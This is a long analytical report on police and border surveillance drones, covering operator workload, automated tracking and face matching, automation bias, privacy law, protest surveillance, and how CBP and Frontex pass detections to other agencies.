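Even in transit, four drones is an upper limit. The formula leaves out the time a pilot needs to switch between drones. If each switch takes five extra seconds, 60/25 + 1 gives 3.4, so the pilot can handle three. The formula also works only if the drones need attention one at a time. If each of the four drones in the example needs attention a quarter of the time, at random, two or more will need the pilot at once about 26 percent of the time. A helicopter passing through could make all four need attention together.

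Experiments suggest that these omissions make the estimate much too high. In 2008 the engineers Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time to the estimate and tested it with a simulation of several uncrewed aircraft. The predicted number of aircraft per operator fell by as much as 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation and were slow to notice that an aircraft needed them. With highly automated aircraft that needed a person only for exceptions, the number still fell by 36 percent. An estimate of four drones would drop to about 1.3 with the larger reduction and 2.6 with the smaller. The simulated missions were not police calls, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

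In 2023, however, Julie Adams and colleagues reported that one person had commanded a swarm of 100 ground and air robots in military field exercises. The commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander completed the missions. The commander assigned tasks to robots, many of them in groups, and didn't have to watch a stranger's hands closely in each of 100 video feeds. The result suggests that software can raise the number of aircraft a person directs almost without limit, without much changing the number of scenes a person can follow.

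Skydio answered the FAA's question about workload with a list of software features. A police department can get better evidence about its own operation at little cost. It could run drills with two live feeds, have a role-player walk out of a building at an unannounced time, and record how often and how quickly the pilot reports it.

### Control of the aircraft and control of the policing

None of the 29 questions answered in the FAA's guidance concerns what the camera may film, whom the drone may follow or for how long. A pilot could follow the wrong man for half an hour at 180 feet, with the drone's lights flashing and no other aircraft nearby, without breaking any of the waiver conditions in the guidance.

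The FAA does try to protect people on the ground from falling drones. Outside life-threatening emergencies, a drone that flies over people must meet certain safety standards or carry protection such as a parachute. The FAA reminds departments that not every call is such an emergency and that a crowd usually doesn't count as one. John Meehan, an FAA official, said his team regularly sees agencies claim that they need a waiver for safety while shifting risk from officers to bystanders. These rules constrain police, but they cover only physical injury.

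A few flight rules help residents, though they weren't written for that purpose. Police drones flying under the waiver must keep an anti-collision light on day and night, and on flights beyond line of sight they must normally broadcast their identity and location. Both requirements make secret surveillance harder. The proposed Part 108 would also require operators to record each flight's purpose, path and the names of assigned staff. The current waiver requires reports of incidents but no regular reports on flights.

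The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) describes automation as a way to "reduce reliance on individual decisions and actions." That makes sense for avoiding power lines, but when a drone follows someone home, the resident has an interest in having a particular person decide that it should.

The FAA sets how many aircraft a pilot may supervise, but the department also has to set how many scenes one person may watch. When officers are relying on a drone's video, the person watching it should watch no other scene. That person doesn't have to be the pilot. Miami Beach already gives the radio to a second person, and Skydio's software lets a colleague view a drone's video without being able to steer it. If nobody else is free when a second such call comes in, the pilot should have to choose one and tell the officers at the other scene that they have lost their view.

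## Watching, following and identifying people

A pilot watching only one scene still has to choose whom to follow, and may have to work out who that person is. Software can now do part of both jobs. Following a car only requires tracking one moving object, but identifying the driver requires matching an image against a record, and a wrong match can send armed officers after an innocent person.

### From following a car to matching a face

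DroneXL (2026) reported that in one hour in June 2026, four San Francisco police drones tracked a suspected car-parts thief across the city until officers tackled him at an apartment complex. The pilots may have steered the whole way, but software can now do this for them. Flock Safety's *Flock Aerodome Software Updates* (2025) advertises a feature that follows a vehicle after one click, matching its speed and direction. Flock's drones can also follow people, according to SlashGear's *Flock Cameras Capture A Whole Lot More Than Your License Plate Number*.

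The pilot chooses the target with that click, but the software may later switch to a different one. Flock's feature predicts a car's path while buildings or trees hide it. If a silver sedan then emerges, the software infers that it is the same car. Skydio's co-founder Adam Bry admitted in MIT Technology Review's *AI-Powered Drone Will Follow You Around and Take Pictures* that an early consumer model would confuse people whom a human would also struggle to tell apart. Trackers have improved since, but two people in black hoodies still look alike from above. When a drone loses sight of a target and appears to find it again, the pilot should tell officers that the match is only probable until a license plate or another distinctive detail confirms it.

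Flock also sells a feature that lets drones read license plates. The operator zooms in on a plate, and the software checks it against lists of wanted vehicles. Not every Flock drone runs this feature, but Redondo Beach, California, planned to turn it on, according to EFF. EFF warns that some governments may approve a drone without realizing that it can read plates.

When an alert from a fixed plate reader prompts a drone launch, the operator can compare the car below with the reader's picture, according to Flock Safety. The drone's image is useful for catching a misread plate, but it can't show that a stolen car was returned to its owner and never taken off the list. SlashGear reports that Oakland's 293 plate readers made more than 638 million reads in 2025. Even if only one read in ten million produced a false alert, the city would get about 64 a year.

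Flock customers can also search footage by typing a description. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* gives the example "man in blue shirt and cowboy hat." The search matches clothing, and an officer must then decide whether the person wearing it is the suspect. A department should ask whether drone video goes into this search. If it does, a drone flying to a call could film a man who then turns up in an unrelated investigation.

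Face matching from police drones is less established. In June 2024, Biometric Update reported that American police had not yet put face recognition on drones, although San Francisco voters had just passed Proposition E, which allows it. Flock says it doesn't run face recognition. The FBI has since sought drones capable of face recognition, according to DroneXL (2025). *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) found that at least one British force has discussed using drone cameras to identify people at protests.

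Police can run a still from a drone's video through a separate face recognition program, so the drone itself doesn't need the software. Illinois bans onboard face recognition during police flights and, outside certain emergencies, bans running drone footage through such software afterward. Minnesota requires police to get a warrant before deploying a drone with face matching.

| What the software does | Police use from drones | What a person has to confirm |
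|---|---|---|
| Follows a person or car | Police follow both; one-click following is on sale | The choice of target, and that it is still the same one |
| Reads plates | On sale; at least one department planned to turn it on | The characters, the state, the vehicle and the listing |
| Searches by description | On sale for camera footage | That the person is the suspect and not just dressed like the suspect |
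| Matches faces | None on American police drones as of June 2024; some states restrict it | That two images show the same person |

### Why confirming a match may add little

Reviewing a face match is often harder than it seems. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), the psychologist David White and colleagues tested a system that screens passport applications for fraud. The software compared a photo with a large database and listed the closest faces. Participants had to decide which face, if any, was the applicant's, and got more than half of the adult cases wrong. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students. Highly trained facial examiners were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

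Reviewing the software's matches is difficult because it has already removed everyone who looks different from the suspect. A larger database is more likely to contain a stranger who closely resembles the suspect. The reviewer therefore has to judge the faces that were hardest for the software to tell apart, usually from the same picture the software used.

The software's result also influences the person reviewing it. In three experiments published in 2018, Matthew Fysh and Markus Bindemann, psychologists at the University of Kent, showed people pairs of faces with labels such as "same" or "different." In all three, people made more mistakes when the label was wrong.

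John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin looked into why this happens in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition* (2020). They asked 376 volunteers to rate how similar pairs of faces were. Some saw an earlier decision about each pair, which the researchers said came from either a computer or a person. The decision shifted their ratings by a full step on the scale, whichever source they believed it came from.

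The volunteers could tell matching from non-matching pairs equally well with and without the labels, so they were still comparing the faces. But the labels changed how much resemblance they required before calling two faces a match. This suggests that telling reviewers to concentrate harder won't remove the bias. A department would do better to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's.

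Drone footage can make the comparison harder. In 2017, Bindemann and colleagues found that people were poor at identifying others from a small drone's video, even people they knew, and had trouble judging sex, race and age. McNabb (2018), in *Can Drone Images Be Used to Identify People?*, reported a similarly discouraging review by Fysh and Bindemann. Cameras are much better now, but a steep angle can still hide a face. None of these experiments tested police monitoring drone footage, so their error rates may not apply to that work. A label would probably still influence officers' judgment, though.

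A second reviewer helps only if the two work separately. Suppose the software makes 100 false matches and the first reviewer catches half of them. A second reviewer who doesn't know the first one's decisions might catch half of the remaining 50, leaving 25. One who sees the first reviewer's approval and defers to it leaves all 50. The figure of 25 also assumes that the two make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if they are looking at the same blurry image.

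Police can check a face match better with different evidence than by looking at the same picture again. Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a false face match. In a 2024 settlement, the city agreed that police would not arrest anyone on a match alone, or on a photo lineup that follows directly from one. The lineup rule matters because a witness may pick the same lookalike that the software matched.

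### How a label reaches an armed officer

In Chula Vista's taco shop case, the operator was watching live and saw the man light a cigarette with his "gun". The correction reached the officers before they confronted him, and it described what he had done, which gave them more information than "no weapon" would have. However, in March 2026 a police commander told California's Santa Ana Police Oversight Commission (2026) that no current data supported the claim that drones reduce the use of force.

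In San Francisco in 2009, a plate reader on a police car misread one digit of the plate on Denise Green's Lexus and matched it to a stolen truck. The photo was too dark to read. The officers in the car radioed the misread number to a dispatcher, who confirmed that a plate with that number was stolen. A sergeant who heard this assumed the officers had checked the actual plate, and he stopped Green without reading her full plate himself. Officers pointed guns at her, made her kneel and handcuffed her. In 2014 a federal appeals court ruled that a jury could find the stop unreasonable.

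Several people handled the alert, and each could have compared the car with the listing. The dispatcher's confirmation added nothing because the lookup was accurate but the number was wrong. Flock's advertisement for plate reading from drones describes a similar sequence. A drone's camera picks up a car leaving a burglary alarm, and the software flags the plate as stolen and immediately alerts officers, who then "know they are dealing with a felony suspect." The alert doesn't establish that, since the driver may be the owner or may have borrowed the car. A safer message would be "unconfirmed plate hit for a stolen truck; the car we see is a Lexus."

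Corrections also have to reach everyone who received the alert. In October 2025, gun-detection software at a high school in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a 16-year-old student's bag of chips for a gun. School security staff reviewed the alert and canceled it, but the principal didn't realize this and contacted the school's police officer, who called for support. Armed officers then handcuffed the student. A drone desk should send a correction over the same channel as the alert and ask the officers to acknowledge it.

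### What the San Francisco videos showed

Most people in drone footage never become suspects. The most detailed public evidence of how police film them was exposed by accident. In December 2025, someone at the San Francisco Police Department created a link to live video from five drones. The link required no access code and was set to expire after a year. Two security researchers, Sam Curry and Maik Robert, found it the following June and recorded about 48 hours of drone operations before Skydio and the police took it down. The researchers gave the recordings to WIRED, which published its findings in July 2026.

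The archive held 60 videos from 20 flights. According to DroneXL's summary, the drones filmed hundreds of people and vehicles and clearly captured dozens of faces. Under department policy, operators were supposed to keep uninvolved people out of the footage where possible and turn cameras away from private places, yet the cameras recorded from takeoff to landing. One drone filmed officers through the windows of a high-rise apartment during a welfare check. An analyst at the ACLU, a civil-liberties group, watched more than three hours of the footage and saw nobody look up or seem aware of a drone.

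DroneXL argues that a well-run program doesn't film the ground on the way to a call, and it praises Montgomery County for pointing its cameras at the horizon. The ACLU analyst replies that a forward-facing camera captures too many windows and rooftops to protect privacy. Both may be right about different places. In a suburb, the view toward the horizon may be mostly trees and roofs. San Francisco's drones fly to calls at about 300 to 400 feet, according to WIRED's reporters in KQED's *Drones, Plate Readers, and AI Facial Recognition* (2026), and at that height the view includes the upper floors of apartment buildings. To protect privacy, a dense city would have to stop both recording and streaming on the way to a call.

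On one flight, a drone followed two young men in a car and zoomed in through the open sunroof until the passenger's phone screen was visible. The men parked, took a basketball out of the trunk and went to play, and the drone left. The department said plainclothes officers were investigating a "suspicious person in a vehicle." The ACLU analyst admitted that he had begun to find the men's driving suspicious too, though they were probably looking for parking. Knowing that police were suspicious affected how he saw the men, even though no software had labeled them.

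The department said outsiders had accessed the link without authorization. Bry, now Skydio's chief executive, conceded in *No data breach but plenty we can do better* that the product had made such a link much too easy to create and hadn't shown customers who was watching. In September 2026 a police captain told the city's police commission that the department didn't know whether anyone else had accessed the data, according to 48 Hills' *SFPD drone spying policy faces backlash* (2026).

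### American law on looking from above

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but the Supreme Court has held that some observation from aircraft is not a search. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police flew a plane at 1,000 feet over a fenced yard and saw marijuana. The Court held that they needed no warrant, because anyone flying over could have seen the plants. In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), it reached the same result for an officer who looked through gaps in a greenhouse roof from a helicopter at 400 feet. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who cast the deciding vote, relied on how often the public flies at that height. By that reasoning, residents could lose protection as delivery drones become common.

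Whether police need a warrant to observe a home from a drone can depend as much on the sensor as on the height. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court held that pointing a thermal imager at a house to learn what is happening inside is a search. Some police drones carry thermal cameras, and a pilot who scans a home with one needs a warrant or an emergency, even if using an ordinary camera from the same spot would be lawful.

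Courts have become stricter about police use of records of where people go. Baltimore police photographed about 90 percent of the city from planes for up to twelve hours a day, and later used the images to reconstruct people's movements. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that using the images this way was a search. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held that police also conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location history, even if it covers only about two hours. UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the majority refused to limit protection to monitoring that lasts beyond a certain time.

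In *Vote No on DGO 10.12 to Instead Create a Working Group* (2026), the San Francisco Public Defender's Office uses both rulings to argue against drone patrols, but accepts that *Chatrie* doesn't make every brief flight a search. In both cases, police went back through stored records. Following one car live for ten minutes is closer to ordinary police work on public roads. But storing months of drone video and letting officers search it by plate or description starts to resemble Baltimore's program. The software used to search stored video may therefore create more legal risk than the camera.

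Some state constitutions protect privacy more than the federal one does. California's Supreme Court held in 1985 that police needed a warrant to examine an enclosed backyard from the air. In *State v. McKelvey* (2024), troopers had photographed a greenhouse from a plane with a zoom lens. Alaska's Supreme Court held that police need a warrant to use binoculars or a zoom lens from an aircraft to look into the private area around a home. It reasoned that the chance of a passenger glimpsing the yard doesn't entitle police to study it under magnification. Since drones routinely carry zoom lenses, the ruling would cover much of what an Alaskan police drone could do near a house.

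Cases about drones themselves have settled little so far. Karp reports that Michigan's Supreme Court let a township use drone photographs of a couple's land in a civil case without deciding whether taking them was an unconstitutional search. Residents of Sonoma County, California, have sued over code-enforcement drones that they say filmed fenced yards and hot tubs, and one plaintiff learned that a drone had photographed her outdoor bathtub.

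State legislatures have written more specific rules. Florida and Minnesota generally require a warrant before police gather evidence with a drone, except in cases such as threats to life. The Massachusetts House voted 155 to 1 for a bill that would require a warrant for drone surveillance or location tracking, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette. Drones used as first responders often fly to emergencies, so a warrant law may not prevent the launch. It matters more if the pilot wants to keep watching after the emergency ends.

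San Francisco is trying to draw this line in police policy. The San Francisco Police Department's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (2026), a draft order from June, would have allowed drones in almost "any situation in which a member may be deployed." Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, warned that the proposal could bring general surveillance of the city. The police commission passed an amended version 5 to 1 on October 14, subject to approval by the Board of Supervisors. According to Solinsky Duryea (2026), in *Police commission advances new SFPD drone policy, despite protest*, the amended version bars "general surveillance" and requires a warrant to use a drone explicitly to look into a home or enclosed yard. Because of the word "explicitly," the warrant rule might not cover many of the windows in the leaked videos, which drones filmed on their way somewhere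 else.

### European limits on face recognition

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, whether the camera is on a pole or a drone. The narrow exceptions are searching for missing people and certain crime victims, preventing a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and looking for suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must first pass its own law allowing such use, and a court or independent authority must approve each case. In an emergency, police may start before they have approval, but they must request it within 24 hours.

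The ban covers identification, so it doesn't stop a drone from following an unnamed woman in a red jacket. Matching faces in recorded footage falls under separate, looser rules.

Article 14 of the Act requires that the people overseeing high-risk AI be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias. The experiment by Howard and colleagues suggests that awareness may not be enough, since the labels influenced people who were still paying attention.

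The same article has a stronger rule for remote face recognition. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification matters because a second officer who merely approves the first one's answer adds little. But EU or national law can waive this check for police, border, migration and asylum work if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A waiver is easy to defend when someone is about to be killed, but less so for a routine search, where a second check takes a few minutes and a false match could put someone in a cell overnight.

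Article 14 was due to apply to these systems from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027. A European force that buys face-matching software before then could write the two-person check into its own procedures.

### Drones over protests

Police have flown drones over political gatherings for years. Maftah's review for Berkeley describes two county sheriffs' offices flying them over peaceful protests in Berkeley and Richmond in 2017. San Francisco police flew them over the city's Pride celebration for more than five hours in June 2024, according to a newspaper analysis cited by the public defender. More recently, Los Angeles police flew drones over protests against President Trump and immigration enforcement, according to flight data reported in IBTimes UK's *LAPD Drone Flight Data Reveals Secret Spying On Anti-Trump And Anti-ICE Protests*. Federal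 border agencies have also flown aircraft over protests.

A drone above a crowd can help police find a blocked exit or an injured person. At a political event, its footage also records who attended and whom they stood with. Even if police don't use face recognition that day, they could run it on the footage later, for as long as they keep the footage.

People who object to drone surveillance may struggle to challenge it in court. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled that people could not sue over Army surveillance just because it had discouraged them from political activity; they had to show a more specific harm. In 1989 a federal appeals court was more receptive to churches whose members had stopped attending after government agents secretly recorded services. Quiet drones make this kind of harm harder to prove, because a drone that people don't notice can't keep them away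 from a protest. It may still deter them later, when they learn that police were watching.

San Francisco police said they were "not interested" in using drones to monitor people exercising First Amendment rights. The public defender answered that what police intend now doesn't limit future officers, and asked for a written rule. Maftah goes further and recommends that Berkeley ban drones at assemblies altogether. A ban is easier to check than a rule about camera angles, since nobody in the crowd can tell whether the pilot is zooming in. But it would also leave police without a drone in an emergency. A city could reduce this problem by allowing a launch after a specific emergency, such as gunfire or a crush, and requiring the drone to leave once the emergency is over.

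### Should control cover the choice of whom to watch?

There are good reasons to reserve the term "meaningful human control" for weapons. If it also covers every camera movement, people may take it less seriously where lives are at stake. Officers on foot look at people all day without asking permission, and courts don't require a reason for each glance. Watching can also spare someone a worse encounter. The two basketball players never learned that police suspected them. Without the drone, officers might have pulled them over, and the stop might have gone badly.

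An officer on foot can follow only one person at a time and usually risks being seen, so police have to choose whom to follow, and that person has some chance of noticing. A drone largely removes both limits. An ACLU analyst points out that following a car around the city with another car would take significant resources. With a drone, it takes almost none, so police need only a weak reason to start following someone.

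The effects also fall unevenly. San Francisco's flights have concentrated in the Mission, South of Market and the Tenderloin, according to ABC7 News' *A look at SFPD's new drone program*. Maftah counts these among the city's areas with the most minority and low-income residents. People who live there spend more time under the cameras, whether or not they are suspected of anything. Police could reply that drones go where people report crimes, and the most common reasons for flights were stolen vehicles, robbery and burglary.

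The reason for watching matters, as the public defender's objection to patrols shows. A pilot responding to a robbery report knows where to fly, whom to look for and when to end the flight. On patrol, the pilot looks at people first and then decides whether any of them seem suspicious. The letter cites five California departments, including Chula Vista's, that prohibit drone patrols or random drone surveillance, or say they don't conduct them.

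San Francisco's June draft would have let operators decline all or part of a mission because of policy, safety or aviation rules. But a pilot can't refuse to follow someone on policy grounds if the policy allows almost everything. To make the power to refuse useful, a department has to say which reasons for following someone are too weak.

The requirement for human control should grow with the intrusion, because the case against extending it, though strong for a glance, is weak for a ten-minute pursuit. The reason for launching the drone is enough to justify looking around the scene of a call. To follow someone away from the scene, the pilot should state a reason and set a time limit, perhaps five minutes. Before the pilot continues past that limit, a colleague should watch the video and describe what the person is doing, and only then hear why the pilot is suspicious. In the basketball case,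 the colleague would probably have described two men driving around slowly, and the pilot would have needed a better reason to continue.

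## Border drones and decisions split between agencies

When a city's drone pilot sends officers after the wrong person, the pilot and the officers answer to the same chief, who can correct both and change the rule that failed. Border agencies, however, often pass their drone video, or what they learn from it, to another organization, so the person watching the video may have no power over what happens to the people in it. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) flies drones for other federal agencies, and Frontex, the European Union's border agency, tells foreign coast guards where it has found migrants' boats.

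### What the agencies fly

CBP has at least 10 Predators, according to WOLA's *Weekly U.S.-Mexico Border Update* (2025), a bulletin from a human rights group in Washington. These are unarmed versions of a military drone, the MQ-9, and can fly for many hours. They carry daylight and infrared cameras and stream video to officers on the ground. Border Patrol, the part of CBP that polices the land between official crossings, flies small drones. A Border Patrol official says in Skydio's recorded talk *How U.S. Border Patrol Uses sUAS to Enhance Officer Safety* that it has about 500 of them and 2,000 trained operators.

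The Predator fleet has barely grown in a decade. Marfa Public Radio (2015) reported that CBP had nine in January 2015, after losing one off California. CBP's units on the Canadian border had three drones in 2019 and two in 2024, according to *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO). Crewed and uncrewed aircraft together flew about 8,300 enforcement hours along that border in fiscal 2024, up 7 percent from 2019.

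CBP now has much more money for drones. CBP (2026) planned to spend $403 million on them in fiscal 2026, plus $30 million on medium-sized ones and $174 million to run the drone program through fiscal 2029. CBP didn't name the aircraft in the plan, so the $403 million could buy a few large drones or many small ones. The plan also includes $1.3 billion for surveillance towers over several years.

Frontex has flown a drone from Malta since May 2021, alongside several crewed planes. The drone is a Heron, a fairly large unarmed surveillance aircraft, according to Sunderland and Pezzani (2022), in *HRW reports use of aerial surveillance tech.* Private companies operate the drone and the planes under contract.

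Towers along parts of the US border already detect movement by radar, turn a camera toward it, and automatically label what is there as a person or a vehicle. They then alert agents, who make the final decision about what the tower has found. Border Patrol may extend this to drones. *AI drone "first responders" could soon track migrants at US border* (Rahman, 2026) reports that procurement records from November 6, 2026 describe drones that would launch from docks when a tower or sensor sends an alert, track several people or vehicles at once, and aim their cameras before alerting an agent. CBP was still researching the market and had not decided to buy any.

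According to the records, Border Patrol wants a drone in the air within five minutes of an alert, and ideally within three. A police dock can launch one in 20 seconds. Border Patrol's slower target gives an agent enough time to check the tower's image and refuse the launch, so the agency has little reason to let the alert launch the drone automatically.

### What the auditors found

Auditors have questioned the value of the large drones for more than a decade. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection's Unmanned Aircraft System Program* (2014) found that after eight years CBP could not show that its drones were effective and had not counted all their costs. The inspector general, John Roth, told reporters there was "no evidence that the drones contribute to a more secure border." The audit's summary was milder and accepted that the program contributed something.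 CBP disputed many of the findings and responded with a long list of statistics on its results.

Both sides could be partly right, because drone flights can lead to arrests without anyone knowing whether a cheaper plane would have led to the same ones. To settle that, CBP needs to set a measure of success in advance, and it still lacks a full one for the northern border. GAO asked for such measures in 2019. Border Patrol and CBP's air and marine division agreed and took some steps, but GAO found in February 2026 that they had not finished and raised the matter again in June.

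The case for the smaller drones is stronger. The inspector general found that they gave agents a quick view of a scene at lower cost than other aircraft, according to Defense Daily's *Small Drones Improve Border Patrol's Operations But Limitations Exist, DHS IG Says*. The audit also listed technical failures, maintenance problems and an aging fleet.

### From a sensor to an agent

A detection is useful only if someone acts on it. On the Canadian border, civilian specialists watch the camera feeds and ground sensors and answer agents' radio calls. At the end of fiscal 2024, Border Patrol had filled 88 of the 115 specialist jobs there, or 77 percent. The shortage was worst in the Swanton sector, which had filled 57 percent of its specialist jobs and made 79 percent of the northern border's apprehensions that year. The number of ground sensors in Swanton had meanwhile increased from 804 to 1,393.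 A senior official told GAO that Border Patrol had no plan to improve hiring or retention and expected these specialists to leave for better careers.

Alerts also depend on working communications. Seven of the eight northern sectors reported that poor cellular coverage delayed pictures from their sensors or limited where they could put those sensors. Agents at 28 of 49 stations had trouble with their radios.

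Small failures add up along such a chain. Suppose a sensor has to detect someone walking, software has to label them a person, the alert has to arrive, a specialist has to read it in time, and an agent has to reach the place. If each step works 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, agents reach the person only 59 percent of the time, even though every office involved could truthfully report 90 percent success.

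For a lost or injured person, one of these failures can be fatal. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026) describes the case of José Morales Bernal, 31, who crossed into New Mexico on April 8, 2024. He was within range of three new towers made by the defense company Anduril, but landfill workers noticed him before Border Patrol did. Searchers later found his body 360 feet from the nearest tower, and an autopsy found that he had died of exposure, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026), a summary of the reporters' work.

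The reporters compared nearly 4,000 places where people had found human remains with the positions of nearly 600 towers. They counted more than 1,050 deaths within the towers' advertised range between 2015 and early 2026, including more than 110 near Anduril's towers. Current and former agents and officials said that software mistook groups of people for cattle and that agents were too stretched to answer every alert.

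Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that a death nearby does not mean a tower missed someone. The second point is fair, because a tower may have alerted agents who never came. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the 1,050 deaths without also knowing how many people crossed the same ground safely. CBP could find out which deaths followed a missed detection and which followed an ignored alert, but according to the summary, it doesn't formally investigate this.

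The cattle errors also show a limit of human review. An agent who checks every alert can reject false ones but never sees the people whom the software has labeled as cows. Older towers had no such filter because a person had to watch their feeds all day, though with a quarter of the specialist jobs empty, some feeds may have gone unwatched. To find missed people, a supervisor would have to review a random sample of the recordings that produced no alert.

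### The central Mediterranean

Frontex's detections at sea pass through at least three organizations. A contractor's crew flies the aircraft. Its video goes to a situation center at Frontex headquarters in Warsaw, where staff decide when to raise an alert about a boat and whom to tell. A coast guard, a merchant ship or a rescue charity then goes to the boat.

Human Rights Watch (2022) and Border Forensics, a group that investigates violence at borders, spent a year investigating what those alerts led to. They sent Frontex 30 requests for documents. In answering 27 of them, Frontex identified thousands of relevant documents and released 86, most heavily redacted. Border Forensics' *Airborne Complicity* explains that the researchers therefore bought flight-tracking data for May 2020 to September 2022 and identified the aircraft that flew for Frontex. An aircraft on patrol follows a regular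 pattern, so a sudden loop or U-turn suggests that the crew has found something. The researchers compared these turns with survivors' accounts, rescue groups' records, Frontex's own incident database and two classified EU documents that gave the coordinates of interceptions.

Border Forensics' *EU's Drone Another Threat to Migrants and Refugees* reconstructs one day, July 30, 2021, in detail. Frontex's database credits its aircraft with detecting five boats that day. The classified documents list five interceptions, whose positions seem to match at least three of the drone's unusual turns. One interception took place in Malta's search and rescue area. The crew of the charity ship *Sea-Watch 3*, who were nearby and ready to help, happened to see it, but Frontex had not alerted them. The report says Libyan forces took at least 228 people from two of that day's boats back to Libya.

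In 2021, Libyan forces captured 32,400 people at sea and returned them to Libya, where they faced systematic abuse. Border Forensics calculated that Frontex's aerial surveillance had supplied the intelligence for almost a third of these captures, or roughly 10,000 people. Frontex's database also suggested that its aircraft played very little part in finding the boats whose passengers landed in Italy or Malta.

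The researchers also found that Libyan forces intercepted more boats on days when Frontex flew longer. This is weaker evidence than the database, because calm weather could increase both flights and interceptions. They found no correlation between flying time and the death rate, which they took as evidence against Frontex's claim to save lives. But if Frontex flew more when crossings were more dangerous, its aircraft could have saved people without the death rate falling.

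Frontex says that its surveillance supports rescue and that it shares the information with coastal authorities, including Libya's. This is partly persuasive, since a crowded boat can sink within hours and a Libyan patrol may be the closest vessel. But it doesn't explain why Frontex didn't alert a nearby rescue ship on July 30. The practice seems to have continued, since Il Post's *Nel Mediterraneo ormai i migranti si respingono con i droni* (2025) describes a Frontex system that excludes rescue charities and helps Libya and Tunisia intercept migrants more effectively.

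### Who controls the result?

One could argue that Frontex controls only the detection and so, like a 911 dispatcher, isn't responsible for what the responders do. Nobody blames the dispatcher if the paramedics drop the patient, and emergency services could not work if everyone who passed on a location had to answer for everything that followed.

A dispatcher who could choose among several ambulances but kept calling one whose crew beat its patients would share the blame. Frontex's staff similarly choose whom to alert, and the mistreatment of people returned to Libya is well documented. Staff can't control what a Libyan crew does, but they can often foresee it, and sometimes they can call someone else. Choosing whom to alert is therefore the decision that most needs a person with the knowledge and authority to refuse.

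Dividing the work also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Italy had violated human rights law by returning people to Libya after its ships picked them up at sea. If a Libyan crew picks them up instead, they never board a European ship. Border Forensics calls this "refoulement by proxy," where refoulement means returning people to a place where they face serious harm. It also fails the tracing condition, because staff in Warsaw understand the likely outcome while responsibility for the interception falls on Libya.

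### Predators over Los Angeles

The same division can arise within one government. In June 2025, people in Los Angeles protested against raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people from inside the country. Reporters showed from flight data and air traffic control recordings that two Predators were flying above the protests. The aircraft had flown over the weekend without a callsign, which made them harder to identify. CBP then confirmed for the first time that it was flying them, and said it was supporting ICE, according to 404 Media's *CBP Confirms It Is Flying Predator Drones Above Los Angeles*.

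CBP described the flights as "officer safety surveillance." When reporters asked about further days of flights, the Department of Homeland Security, which runs both agencies, did not answer directly. It said crewed and uncrewed aircraft had supported federal officers in the area and made them safer, KVIA reported.

On June 10, the department also posted drone video on social media. The clip, labeled "DHS drone footage of LA rioters," showed burning vehicles and protesters facing police, and the post told California's politicians to call off the "mob." palabra's *Predator drones shift from border patrol to protest surveillance* notes that nobody could tell whether a Predator had filmed it. Drone video can help officers avoid danger without being posted on social media. Senator Markey's office's *Letter to DHS on Aerial Surveillance* accepted that extraordinary circumstances could justify drones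 over a protest, but warned that the department could run face recognition on the footage.

CBP already flew drones for other agencies routinely. Between March 2024 and March 2025 it flew them for ICE at least 50 times, and also for agencies such as the FBI, according to logs obtained for 404 Media's *CBP Flew Drones to Help ICE 50 Times in Last Year*. On the northern border, 22 percent of the enforcement hours that CBP's air division flew from 2019 to 2024 supported other federal, state or local agencies, though that figure includes crewed aircraft.

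According to HSToday, an earlier GAO audit found that at some locations CBP had not documented how to coordinate joint Predator missions. The audit also found weaknesses in CBP's mission data, including the names of the agencies it helped. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CBP Has Not Ensured Safeguards for Data Collected Using Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) found that insiders or outsiders could compromise CBP's surveillance systems.

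In July 2025 Representative Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, introduced the Ban Military Drones Spying on Civilians Act, and the House referred it to two committees. The bill would bar federal agencies from spending money on flying certain drones to watch "United States persons engaged in protests or civil disobedience." It covers the MQ-9, other drones built on military airframes, long-endurance drones, and any that can reach 10,000 feet, according to DefenseScoop's *California lawmaker looks to curb agencies from using military drones*. The president would also have to report every year on new or unauthorized uses, including cases where one agency flew a drone for another that lacked the authority to do so.

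The reporting rule may be more useful than the ban. A ban on one class of drone would still let an agency film the same crowd from a crewed plane, as the department said it had done in Los Angeles. It also wouldn't cover a drone that follows people during an immigration raid where nobody is protesting. The reporting rule deals directly with borrowed drones, and it would matter more each year if CBP uses its new money to enlarge its fleet. The logs of CBP's flights for ICE end in March 2025, before the Los Angeles protests, so they don't show how much CBP flew for ICE in 2026.

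### The five questions across the whole chain

An agency can pass all five control questions for its own part of a decision even when nobody controls the outcome. The table therefore applies the questions to three complete decision chains.

| Question | Tower alert to a Border Patrol agent | Frontex detection passed to Libya | CBP drone flown for ICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person refuse? | Yes, but only for people the software flags | Warsaw can refuse to tell Libya, but can't refuse the interception | CBP can turn down the request |
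| Do they know enough? | Only if a picture arrives | They can foresee the return to Libya, but may misjudge the boat's condition | CBP may not know how ICE will use the video |
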